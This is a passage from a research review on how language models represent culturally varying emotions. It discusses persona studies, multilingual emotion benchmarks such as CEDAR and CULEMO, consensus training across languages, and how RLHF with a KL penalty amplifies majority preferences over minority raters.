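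These figures probably understate how uniform the models were. The paper gives one effective number per emotion and country, which seems to combine the ratings from all four situations. A model that always rated pride 6 after a success and 1 after a failure would get an effective number of 2, even though it never varied its answer to the same question. In a similar case, when the American persona had done poorly on a test, every model gave all the positive emotions the same rating in every run.

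Some of the spread in human answers comes from how people respond to surveys, not from differences in emotion. Some people avoid the ends of a scale, others prefer them, and a few participants in any survey answer carelessly. A model doesn't need to reproduce this part of the spread, so 4.94 is a higher target than necessary. But scale habits are unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

The prompts also included little that would make the models' answers vary. The 198 Americans differed in age, family and temperament, while the model received the same short description 190 times. That description could be read as a question about the typical white American, in which case it would be sensible to give the same number every time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues didn't test whether more detailed personas would have produced more variety. Adding age, region of upbringing or social class might not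 help much, since Salvador and colleagues found no systematic differences by these factors. Either way, the 190 runs are closer to repeated interviews with one American than to a sample of 190 Americans.

Using several models instead of one wouldn't supply much of the missing variety either, because the models' ratings resembled one another more than they resembled the participants' ratings. The average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between a model and people.

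### Newer models and free text

More recent models' answers still vary too little. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026 on materials from 258 psychology experiments. The experiments cover moral judgement, causal reasoning and many other topics besides emotion, and don't compare countries. When a model answered the same question repeatedly, its answers varied very little.

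Wu and colleagues also asked each model to predict the distribution of people's answers. They scored the mismatch between the predicted and actual distributions from 0 to 1. On text experiments the best score was 0.10, while two random halves of the human participants differed by 0.05. Some models can evidently describe the spread of human answers much better than their own answers reproduce it. It isn't known whether this holds for emotions in Mexico or Chile.

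Models are uniform in their written replies as well as on rating scales. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) broke model and human replies to people with problems into tactics, such as giving advice, and looked for recurring sequences. A template common in the models' replies fitted only 40% of human replies in one study and 6.4% in another. The humans in the first study had a background in psychology, so some may have learned a standard way to respond.

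### Why more randomness did not help

The effective number doesn't depend on where on the scale the answers lie. If the group with similar answers in the example moved up by one point, so that 80% of them answered 5, its effective number would still be 1.9. Wasserstein distance measures such shifts. It is the least movement needed to turn one set of answers into the other, where movement is the share of answers moved multiplied by the number of points they move. For example, moving 10% of the answers by two points adds 0.2.

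The varied group's answers would have to change by at least 1.0 points on average to match the similar group's. If everyone in the similar group answered one point higher, this distance would be 1.4. On a six-point scale, the largest possible distance is 5, when everyone in one group answers 1 and everyone in the other answers 6.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues used this distance to measure how far apart the ratings of engaging and disengaging emotions were, for people and for models. The distance doesn't show which ratings tended to be higher, so they tested that separately with the Mann–Whitney U test. The usual method, analysis of variance, didn't work here because it compares differences between groups with the variation inside each group, and the models' answers to a question hardly varied.

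Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each next word, can make its answers less uniform, but a wrong answer that was the most probable remains the most probable. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each word with the probability it has calculated. Other temperatures raise every probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which never changes their order. For example, if a model gives the rating 5 a probability of 98% and the rating 4 the remaining 2%, a temperature of 1.5 changes these to about 93% and 7%.

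*Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) compared how people and a model judge someone's ability from sentences with words such as "only" and "even". In an extreme case of low spread, the model gave the highest possible rating every time the sentence contained "only", at a temperature of 1.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues raised the temperature as far as each model allowed, which was 1.5 for Gemini and DeepSeek and 1 for Phi, Mistral and Qwen. At 1.5, the last three gave mostly unusable answers. Gemini, Phi and Mistral showed no significant change in the effective number, and DeepSeek showed only small increases for Mexico and Chile.

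Qwen's answers for the American persona became much more varied. Their effective number rose by 3.4, to about the level of the American participants. But the answers did not become more like people's. Qwen still rated engaging emotions above disengaging ones for that persona, and it now wrongly portrayed European Americans as more expressive overall than Latin Americans, a comparison it had previously gotten right.

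Small changes in this test mean little. OpenAI's model has a fixed temperature, so its "high-temperature" results are a second run with the same settings. Even so, its effective number for Chile rose by a statistically significant 0.135, and one of its comparisons between the cultures shifted from no difference to a difference in the wrong direction.

### What English prompts and forced choices repaired

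Changing the language helped more. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues repeated the Mexican and Chilean tests in English, all six models matched the human patterns better overall. In the original test, only Mistral and Qwen made Latin Americans more expressive than European Americans, as in the human data. With English prompts, every model except Phi did.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that the models encode knowledge of Latin American cultures better in English than in Spanish. A simpler possibility is that the models tend to give lower ratings in Spanish. The original test compared English answers for Americans with Spanish answers for Mexicans and Chileans, so this tendency would make Latin Americans seem less expressive whatever the models had learned about them. Using English throughout would remove this effect, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. English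 prompts also couldn't correct the main error, because the American persona's prompts were already in English.

In a further test, the models chose between two options instead of giving separate ratings. With some prompts, they picked which of two emotions, such as friendly feelings or pride, the persona would express more strongly. Other prompts included no persona, and the models picked which of two nationalities would express an emotion more strongly.

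The paper reports that most models improved on overall expressiveness in the forced-choice test. GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi now chose the Latin American more than half the time, though Phi did so only 54% of the time. But Mistral and Qwen, which had been right in the original test, chose the Latin American only 14% and 2% of the time. The forced-choice prompts were also all in English, and GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek had already answered correctly in English without a forced choice, so only Phi's improvement might be due to the new format.

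The forced-choice format helped even less with the American persona. Five models still chose the engaging emotion more often, in 54% to 69% of cases, and only Gemini chose it less than half the time (45%). A forced choice can show that a model has the right tendency for a group, but not whether it reproduces how widely people in that group differ.

### The emotional tone of political groups

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that preference learning may explain why the American persona is so warm. A model rewarded for friendly, agreeable replies to users may be just as friendly when it plays someone else. They tested no model from before preference learning, so this remains a hypothesis. They offer another explanation, that models confuse what Americans consider desirable with what Americans express.

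An older study did include models from before alignment training, though it covered political groups in the United States. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) had 36 models write tweets about Covid-19 and abortion, 2,000 for each topic within these debates. They compared these with tweets from real users, classed as liberal or conservative by the news outlets they shared. A program scored every tweet for 11 emotions, including anger, fear and optimism. The researchers compared the resulting mixes of emotions using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap. They also adjusted it so that a mismatch between joy and love counted for less than one between joy and anger.

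As a baseline, He and colleagues measured how much liberals and conservatives differed in the emotional tone of their tweets on topics such as masks. Nearly all the models were further from both groups than the groups were from each other.

Alignment training made most models better at changing their tone to suit a prompt for a liberal or conservative view, whereas pretrained models wrote in nearly the same tone for both. But even with such prompts, nearly all the aligned models stayed further from both liberals and conservatives than the baseline, and GPT-3.5 was the furthest. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 showed much less anger and disgust than people and much more optimism, and the emotions in their text were concentrated in fewer categories. Telling them to write as conservatives made their text more negative and brought its mix of emotions closer to that of people.

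The pattern is consistent with alignment training favouring pleasant replies, as He and colleagues suspect. The evidence is weak, however, because the pretrained and aligned models received differently worded prompts. People who tweet about abortion are also likely to be angrier than the average liberal or conservative, so the models may seem mild partly because they were compared with this group. The method also averages scores over many tweets, so it measures a group's emotional mix but not how much its members differ.

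Later studies have compared models with people more closely. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), models imitated individual political users and replied to the same tweets those users had answered, which removes most differences in topic. The paper reports that models overdo the traits of the users they imitate, a distortion it calls "generative exaggeration".

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared models playing patients with people who play patients for medical training. The people's replies were emotionally neutral 69% of the time. The models' replies were neutral about 18 percentage points less often, and showed more fear, disgust and sadness. A general bias towards cheerfulness can't explain this result, but exaggeration could. Models that exaggerate whatever emotion a role suggests would show too much fear when playing a patient and too much friendliness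 when playing a friendly American.

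## Whether the language of a prompt brings the culture with it

Few people who ask a chatbot for help tell it their nationality, but they do write in their own language. Most people who write in Japanese grew up in Japan, and so did most of the people who wrote the Japanese text in a model's training data. A model might therefore follow Japanese norms when it answers a Japanese prompt, without being told to adopt a Japanese persona.

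For everyday facts, the language of a prompt does bring some of the culture with it. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) found that models' answers drift towards the country most closely linked with the prompt's language. A model that knows its user is British may still mention Shakespeare when asked in English and Cervantes when asked in Spanish. Emotional norms are a harder test, because few people write them down as plainly as the name of a national author.

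### Early tests in Japanese

Havaldar, Rai and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Language Models are not Multicultural*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 19 questions about situations in which emotions differ between cultures. They indicated the culture either by adding a sentence such as "You live in Japan" to an English prompt, or by translating the prompt and naming no country. Eight volunteers, two for each of four languages, rated how closely each answer matched what a native speaker would say. For Chinese and Japanese, the translated prompts produced worse answers than the English ones.

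In one example, GPT-4 was asked how it would feel about confronting a friend in the friend's home. When prompted in English to answer as someone living in Japan, it said it would feel nervous. When prompted in Japanese, it said this would be fun and a good way to deepen the friendship. But the Japanese prompt translated "confronting" as *taiketsu*, a word that also describes a contest, so GPT-4's answer may have been about a game. The volunteers also gave one score for both how natural the language sounded and how fitting the feeling was, so clumsy Japanese could lower the score even when the feeling was right.

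*Analyzing Cultural Representations of Emotions in LLMs through Mixed Emotion Survey* (Dudy, Ahmad et al., 2024) used a firmer standard, a survey in which psychologists had found seven differences between Japanese and American participants. The survey described situations such as being promoted while a colleague receives a warning. Two of the differences concerned mixed feelings, and the others concerned responsibility for other people's feelings and the wish to change the situation. Five models took the survey in Japanese and English. GPT-3.5 reproduced four of the differences and reversed two, while each of the other models, including GPT-4, reproduced three and reversed three. Changing the survey's language affected the answers more than telling the models to answer as a Japanese or American participant, but it didn't reliably make them more like people's answers.

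### Naming the country in English

*CULEMO* (Belay, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger benchmark (a standard test for comparing models) that covers six countries. The researchers wrote 400 questions in English of the form "How would you feel if ...?" and translated them into Amharic, Arabic, German, Hindi and Spanish. At least five native speakers from each country answered every question by choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or "neutral". The most common choice became the correct answer for that country.

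The researchers then gave 11 models the same questions with the country named ("You live in Germany"), once in English and once in the country's language. The table shows the average share of correct answers across all 11 models and the share for Gemini 1.5 Flash alone.

| Country (language) | All models, English prompt | All models, own language | Gemini, English prompt | Gemini, own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
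| United Arab Emirates (Arabic) | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Germany (German) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Ethiopia (Amharic) | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| India (Hindi) | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Mexico (Spanish) | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.64 |

On average, models did better when prompted in English than in the local languages, especially for Ethiopia. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found much the same for Mexican and Chilean personas. But Gemini did as well or slightly better in the local languages. This suggests that the English advantage comes mostly from models that process Amharic or Arabic poorly, and that it is weak evidence of the language in which a model has stored information about Ethiopian feelings.

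Removing the country's name from local-language prompts tests more directly whether language is enough. Without the name, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 21 percentage points in Hindi but only 1 in Spanish, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell by 9 in Amharic. Hindi alone evidently didn't lead GPT-4 to answer as people in India do, even though most Hindi speakers live there.

Naming the country didn't always make the answers vary much either. When asked about parents arranging a marriage without their child's input, GPT-4 answered "anger" for all six countries. The most common human answer was "anger" in the United States and the Emirates, and "neutral" in the other four countries, including Germany. The German answer is surprising, but only about five people gave answers for Germany, and they may not be representative.

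### Situations chosen to divide the languages

Many situations evoke much the same feeling everywhere, and a model can get those right without having learned anything about culture. *Tears or Cheers?* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents CEDAR, a benchmark meant to contain only situations that speakers of different languages respond to differently.

GPT-4.5 generated about 42,000 very short stories, each with a question about how someone in it feels. The stories were based on existing collections of customs and everyday situations, including Japanese moral judgements and a guide to the backgrounds of migrants. A second model then rewrote the stories to address the reader as "you" and deleted words that gave the feeling away.

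The researchers then selected stories mostly by using predictions from three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.5 predicted the emotion in each story in each of seven languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Swahili. The researchers discarded stories on which the three models completely disagreed and stories for which the majority prediction was the same in every language, which left about 7,000. They grouped similar stories and kept the one in each group whose predictions differed most between languages in valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal.

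The result was 1,166 text stories and 400 stories with an image, each in seven languages, or 10,962 items in all. At least five native speakers recruited online then labelled each item with one of 14 emotions, and two more joined if there was no majority. In one story, you finish your work early and secretly play games at your desk while your colleagues keep working. The label is "amusement" in six languages and "embarrassment" in Japanese.

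Dai and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows the percentage of text items that each of four models got right, and the score for always giving a language's most common label. Cohere designed Aya Vision for use in many languages, but Swahili isn't one of them.

| | English | Spanish | Arabic | Hindi | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58 | 53 | 51 | 51 | 43 | 36 | 46 | 47.3 |
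| GPT-4o | 54 | 45 | 47 | 47 | 40 | 43 | 50 | 46.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62 | 34 | 50 | 44 | 48 | 30 | 38 | 44.1 |
| Aya Vision 32B | 53 | 45 | 41 | 46 | 43 | 37 | – | 43.9 |
| Always the most common label | 23 | 22 | 22 | 17 | 21 | 28 | 18 | 21.6 |

Gemini had the highest average of all 17 models, at 47.3%, and also led on the items with images, at 41.1%. Japanese was the weakest language for many of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the four in English, was barely more accurate in Japanese than a program that always answers "embarrassment".

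### What went wrong in Japanese

All 17 models chose embarrassment less often than people did, and nearly all chose amusement more often. Gemini chose amusement about three times as often as people did on the text items. Dai and colleagues describe this more broadly as a preference for high-arousal emotions over calm or subdued ones. In Japanese, the models chose unpleasant low-arousal emotions too rarely, with a shortfall of about 20% of all text items.

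The low-arousal description is a little misleading. Only two of the 14 emotions, sadness and embarrassment, are in the unpleasant low-arousal group, and many people would say that embarrassment is not calm. Since embarrassment labels 326 of the 1,166 Japanese text items and sadness only 70, the 20% shortfall must be mainly a shortage of embarrassment. The error still matters, because a model that predicts amusement where Japanese speakers report embarrassment would misjudge the engaging emotions that psychologists expect to be more prominent in Japan.

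Dai and colleagues also changed the prompt language for two of the models. On Japanese items with images, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 30.5% with a Japanese prompt and 44.1% with an English one. Dai and colleagues suggest that prompting in Japanese may have amplified stereotypes about Japan, and that models may reason in English whatever the prompt language.

The difference is too large to be chance, but the two explanations don't fit it very well. An Arabic prompt also beat the Japanese one, scoring 39.3%, and Arabic has no special connection with either Japan or English. The problem may have been the Japanese prompt itself, for instance because its words for the 14 emotions don't correspond exactly to the English ones. The prompts also named no country and asked only which emotion best matched the situation. A model that gave the same answer it would give for people from any country would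 score badly in Japanese without having misunderstood anything about Japan.

The Aya models' scores varied relatively little across languages, and Dai and colleagues conclude from this that training a model specifically for many languages makes its performance steadier across them. The evidence for this is mixed. The two Aya Vision models' scores leave out Swahili, in which several other models did very badly. Aya-101, an older model that does support Swahili, was steady but averaged only 30.5%. GPT-4o was steadier and more accurate on the text items than Aya Vision 32B, even with Swahili included in its scores.

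### What a majority label hides

Both benchmarks reduce a group's responses to one correct answer per language, which makes them poor tests of variation within a country. If three of five Japanese speakers feel sad in a situation and two feel relieved, while two of five Chinese speakers feel sad and three feel relieved, the labels are "sadness" for Japanese and "relief" for Chinese. This hides the overlap between the groups, even though changing one person's answer in either group would make the labels identical.

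Small panels can also create differences where none exist. If exactly 60% of people in each of two countries would feel sad and 40% relieved, a panel of five would have a majority for sadness about 68% of the time. Two panels, one from each country, would therefore give different labels in about 43% of cases (2 × 0.68 × 0.32). Real panels choose among more emotions, so the exact figure would differ, but the same problem would occur.

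The published agreement figures don't show how serious this is in CEDAR. Dai and colleagues had two more annotators per language label a sample of items, then compared their labels with the existing ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.79 for Arabic to 0.93 for Spanish on text items, and from 0.69 to 0.77 on image items. These figures are high, but they measure how well the two new annotators matched the majority label, not how often the original five agreed with one another.

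The minority annotations suggest that people disagreed often, since 6,477 of the 8,162 text items (79%) had a valid minority label. For these items, the researchers tested four models again and accepted either of the two most common emotions as correct. The models still did better in English than in Japanese or Swahili, so the gap between languages isn't only due to allowing one answer. But even this test can't detect flattening, because a model that always gives the majority's emotion gets full marks, whether the minority was one person in five or nearly half.

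CEDAR also can't show how often models overlook a cultural difference altogether, because models chose its stories. Annotators never saw a story if the models' majority prediction was the same in all seven languages, even if people's feelings about the situation differ between those languages. This selection made the test harder for the models that chose the stories. They had predicted different emotions in different languages for every story, so wherever people agreed across languages, some of those predictions had to be wrong.

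CEDAR still provides good evidence that models often miss the most common response in a language, especially in Japanese. It offers little evidence on whether they represent the range of responses among Japanese speakers, and it treats all Arabic speakers as one culture and all Spanish speakers as another.

### Newer models and other tasks

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, to rate how much one would ideally like to have each of 39 feelings, 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese. English prompts produced a stronger preference for excitement than Chinese prompts did, which matches the difference between Americans and Chinese people. But Chinese prompts didn't produce the stronger preference for calm that Chinese people report.

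Hu and colleagues blame preference learning for reducing the models' emotional answers to those of a relentlessly positive "helpful assistant". Like Bhattacharyya and colleagues, they tested only finished models, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested more recent models, but it examined values in their advice rather than emotions. The study gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas about matters such as arranged marriage and duty to parents. Two other models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Some prompts included a sentence such as "I am from India", in English or in the local language, which lets the study separate the effect of the language from that of the country.

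The language of the prompt made little difference when the country was named. Claude's advice was 0.14 points more collectivist in the local language than in English, while Gemini's was 0.14 points more individualist. GPT-5.4 showed no significant change. Naming the country had a larger effect on all three models than switching language without naming it, the reverse of what Dudy and colleagues found in older models. If this holds for emotions too, a user who wants a culturally informed answer would do better to name their country than to rely on their language.

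All three models gave Japanese users more collectivist advice than survey answers from Japan would suggest, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. That comparison is shaky because it measures ratings of advice against survey averages on topics such as divorce and religion, where Japan ranked as the most individualist of the ten countries, ahead of the United States. The comparison between languages doesn't depend on the survey.

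The best prompt language may also depend on the region. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested cultural sensitivity in seven countries and found that local-language and English prompts both averaged about 47.5%. But local-language prompts did better for Spain, France and Germany, while English prompts did better for Turkey, South Korea, India and Japan. One proposed explanation is that much of the detailed writing about non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English. The differences were mostly small, and seven countries are too few to establish a rule.

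### How Claude's warmth varies by language

Benchmarks use invented situations, but *Claude's values across models and languages*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, analyses 309,815 real conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice on a conflict with a friend. The sample was spread evenly over 20 languages and three models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic has since released more capable models.

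Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, its own replies expressed in each conversation. A statistical method then grouped values that tended to occur together into four scales. The languages differed most on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic, with more polite language, playfulness and praise for the user's ideas. They were most rigorous in English and Russian, where Claude more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence.

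Anthropic adjusted for the task, the topic and the values users expressed, so the pattern doesn't arise simply because Hindi speakers ask about warmer subjects. But the labelling could differ between languages. If Claude labels ordinary Hindi politeness as warmth, some of the measured difference comes from the labelling.

The study measured the tone of Claude's replies, not which feelings Claude expects people to have. Tone still matters to someone who is in distress or wants an honest opinion. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and come away with different ideas of how good it is.

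The researchers don't know what causes the difference and aren't sure how much of it is desirable. Claude may be following the conversational norms of each language. Or training may instil the intended character less reliably in languages with less data, so that Hindi speakers get more praise by accident. Asking Hindi and Russian speakers which replies they prefer would help show whether the difference is a welcome adaptation or a result of uneven training, and Anthropic suggests research of this kind.

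### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers could also try to remove such differences. Resck and colleagues propose C-3PO, a method that uses preference learning to make a model give the same answer in every language. They tested it on everyday knowledge, not emotions, with three small models: Qwen 2.5 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B.

Training starts with a multiple-choice question that mentions no country, which the model answers in eight languages. Its most common answer becomes the consensus, provided the model gave it in at least two languages and no other answer ties with it. For each language, the researchers then make a pair of answers for DPO, a form of preference learning that needs no reward model. The consensus is the preferred answer. The rejected answer is the model's original answer in that language if it differed from the consensus, and otherwise a random alternative.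 Each training step includes all eight versions of a question, so the model learns to move its answers towards the same one across languages.

No human judges which answer is right. Suppose a model is asked in eight languages to name a typical breakfast, and it names rice in three, bread in two, and something different in each of the other three. Training then makes rice more likely in all eight, whether or not speakers of those languages eat it.

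The models became more consistent across languages after training. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement between languages than chance and 1 means complete agreement, Qwen rose from 0.31 to 0.41, Llama from 0.41 to 0.48 and Gemma from 0.58 to 0.66. But Llama got worse at reflecting particular cultures. When told to answer as a person from a certain country, it gave an answer typical of that country 43% of the time after training, down from 50%. Its score on a test of cultural knowledge also fell, from 70% to 62% for the countries covered by the training. A variant with a less strict definition of consensus recovered most of these losses, and Qwen and Gemma lost little or nothing.

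Whether such consistency is good depends on what information the model has about the user. If a woman says that she is Japanese and asks in English how her mother might take some news, the answer should stay the same if she asks again in Spanish, because her mother is the same person. Here consistency corrects a mistake, and it would be useful for questions about emotions as well as facts.

When users say nothing about themselves, the language of the prompt is one of the few clues a model has to their culture. Resck and colleagues accept that adapting to the language is often appropriate in that case, and they recommend their method only where a persona defines the expected culture. But their training questions include no country, and the trained models also became more consistent without a persona. The method therefore also reduces variation in cases where some of it may be legitimate.

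For CEDAR's story about playing games at work, a model that matched the human labels would answer "amusement" in six languages and "embarrassment" in Japanese. Consensus training would treat the Japanese answer as an error and teach the model to say "amusement" there too. Resck and colleagues warn that consistency training could suppress legitimate cultural variation, and mention that someone might deliberately impose one culture's answers on every language. In this example, the variation would be lost without anyone intending it, because the Japanese answer is in the minority.

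## Why learning from pooled preferences favours the most common answer

Consensus training removes minority answers by design, because it defines the most common answer as correct. Ordinary preference learning has no such rule, but it can treat a minority of raters in much the same way because of how developers turn people's choices into a score and train a model to raise it.

### From choices to a single score

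Suppose a user writes that they have just had a furious row with their mother. Reply A says the user's anger is justified, and reply B urges them to make peace. A hundred raters each choose the reply they prefer. Of the 60 raters from country X, 80% choose A, and of the 40 from country Y, 30% do. In total, 48 + 12 = 60 of the 100 raters choose A.

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that connects scores with choices:

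share preferring A = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Here r(A) is the reward, or score, of reply A. Developers normally choose the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. For a single pair of replies, the formula must then give the share observed in the pool, so the gap r(A) − r(B) is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The calculation does not use the raters' countries, so the gap would be the same if 60% of people in each country preferred A.

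The language model is then trained to earn high rewards. If it were trained only for reward, it would always give A, however narrow the majority. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply that 51% of raters prefer, which the model that earns the most reward gives every time.

To keep the model from chasing reward too far, developers add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was after SFT. Training then aims to maximise

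Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

where p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives reply y, p₀(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they move apart.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof of where the maximum lies. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another cannot raise the total. This requires r(y) − β ln(p(y) / p₀(y)) to be the same number for every reply, and solving for p(y) gives

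p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Training multiplies each reply's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. DPO has the same optimum.

If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the odds of A after training are 1.5 to the power 1/β. With β = 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so the model gives A 60% of the time, as often as raters prefer it. With β = 0.1, a value Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. The model then gives A about 98% of the time for users in both countries.

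This is the same calculation as sampling from the raters' preferences at a temperature of 0.1. In principle, a temperature of 10 would undo it, but some of the models that Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested already broke down at 1.5.

### When the model knows the country

An obvious remedy is to give the reward model each rater's country, so it can learn a separate gap for each one. The table compares the results with and without this information, again assuming the reference model gives both replies equally often.

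| | Raters who prefer A | Pooled, β = 1 | Pooled, β = 0.1 | Country known, β = 1 | Country known, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country X | 80% | 60% | 98% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Country Y | 30% | 60% | 98% | 30% | 0.02% |

With β = 0.1, users in Y now get the reply that most people there prefer. But 30% of Y's raters preferred A, and the model gives it in only about one in 5,000 conversations. In X, where 20% of raters preferred B, the model gives B in about one in a million. Training with the user's country therefore captures the difference between countries, but the model still gives nearly everyone in a country the same response. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) warns more generally that a model may reproduce a country's supposed dominant norm and overlook substantial disagreement there.

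Even a model that matches the pool exactly can misrepresent the countries in it. With β = 1 and no knowledge of the country, the model gives A 60% of the time, which matches the pool but neither country. Wu and Bodhwani construct a more extreme case with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures still matches the overall share of 50%.

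Favouring the majority isn't obviously a fault in a chatbot. If it knows nothing about the user, always giving A pleases 60% of people, while giving A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time pleases only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it knows the user's country and always gives the reply that most people there prefer, it pleases 76%. In a simulated survey, though, the same behaviour would suggest that nobody in Y wants to hear that their anger is justified.

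### What the example assumes

The most important simplification is treating the raters' preferences as reports of emotion. The raters said which reply they preferred, not what they would feel. Someone who would be furious with their own mother may still want a chatbot to talk them into ringing her. So a 60% preference for A doesn't mean that 60% of people would be angry, and to get from preferred replies to typical emotions we have to infer what the model learns during training.

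The assumption that the reference model gives both replies equally often is also unrealistic. If it gave A only 10% of the time, then with β = 1 the trained model would give A about 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A. Xiao and colleagues show that this distortion remains even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B, the reference model usually found one of two replies vastly more probable than the other, perhaps because the replies differed in length. However, they compared individual texts. The probability of giving some reply that validates anger is a sum over many texts, so it is probably less lopsided.

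Xiao and colleagues attribute this bias to the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. Both are right, but about different distortions. Maximising reward exaggerates the majority preference among raters, and the penalty preserves the reference model's existing leanings. For example, if raters split evenly between two replies but the reference model gives one of them 95% of the time, training leaves that rate unchanged.

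The size of the effect also depends on details that differ between developers, so its direction is more certain than the figure of 98%. Doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β, so a β of 0.1 means little without the scale of the rewards. Training often stops before it reaches the optimum, which weakens the effect. With more than two replies, a single set of scores may be unable to reproduce all the pairwise shares in a mixed population.

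### Whose preferences enter the pool

In the example, 100 raters judge the same pair of replies, but real datasets seldom have so many ratings per pair. The table compares an influential dataset that Anthropic researchers released in 2022 with two later ones, PRISM and Community Alignment, which were designed to cover more of the world.

| | Anthropic (2022) | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
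| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Links choices to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |

When only one rater judges each prompt, the data never show two people disagreeing about the same pair, so the reward model has to infer how divided people are from similar prompts that other raters judged. If the data don't record which rater made each choice, developers also can't calculate separate gaps for X and Y.

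*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes ratings from people born in 75 countries. Participants wrote their own prompts, many about values or controversial subjects, and rated replies from up to four of 21 models. The sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people, and all participants speak English.

Participants in different regions favoured different models. Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since Kirk and colleagues found that rankings based on 100 people were noisy. People also disagreed within countries. Among Americans, even the most popular model had only a 45% probability of being a participant's favourite out of four. A developer who picked that model for everyone would give most Americans a model they liked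 less than one of the other three.

A model can satisfy a population better on average while leaving some people worse off. In a simulation with the American data, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of 100 people choose one model for the whole population. All-white groups chose models that satisfied the population slightly better on average than the models mixed groups chose, but people who weren't white were worse off.

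Recruiting a wide range of raters doesn't help if the replies they choose between are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, raters who want a faith-based reply can't show that preference.

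The researchers tested how common this problem is by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies selected to express different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within all five countries. But when 21 models answered the same prompts in English, the range of values in their replies covered only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four replies from one model included a traditional one 15% of the time.

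The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. An AI judge chose whichever reply in a pair better expressed a given value, such as traditional values, and they trained Llama models on those choices. With ordinary candidate replies, the fine-tuned models barely moved towards the value, even though the judge applied the same standard every time. Training worked much better when the researchers had a model write all four candidates together and told it to make them represent diverse values. The fine-tuned models then expressed the chosen value better than the originals in roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data and scored the results, so these percentages may overstate how well the method works, but a flaw in the judge would affect the results for both kinds of candidates.

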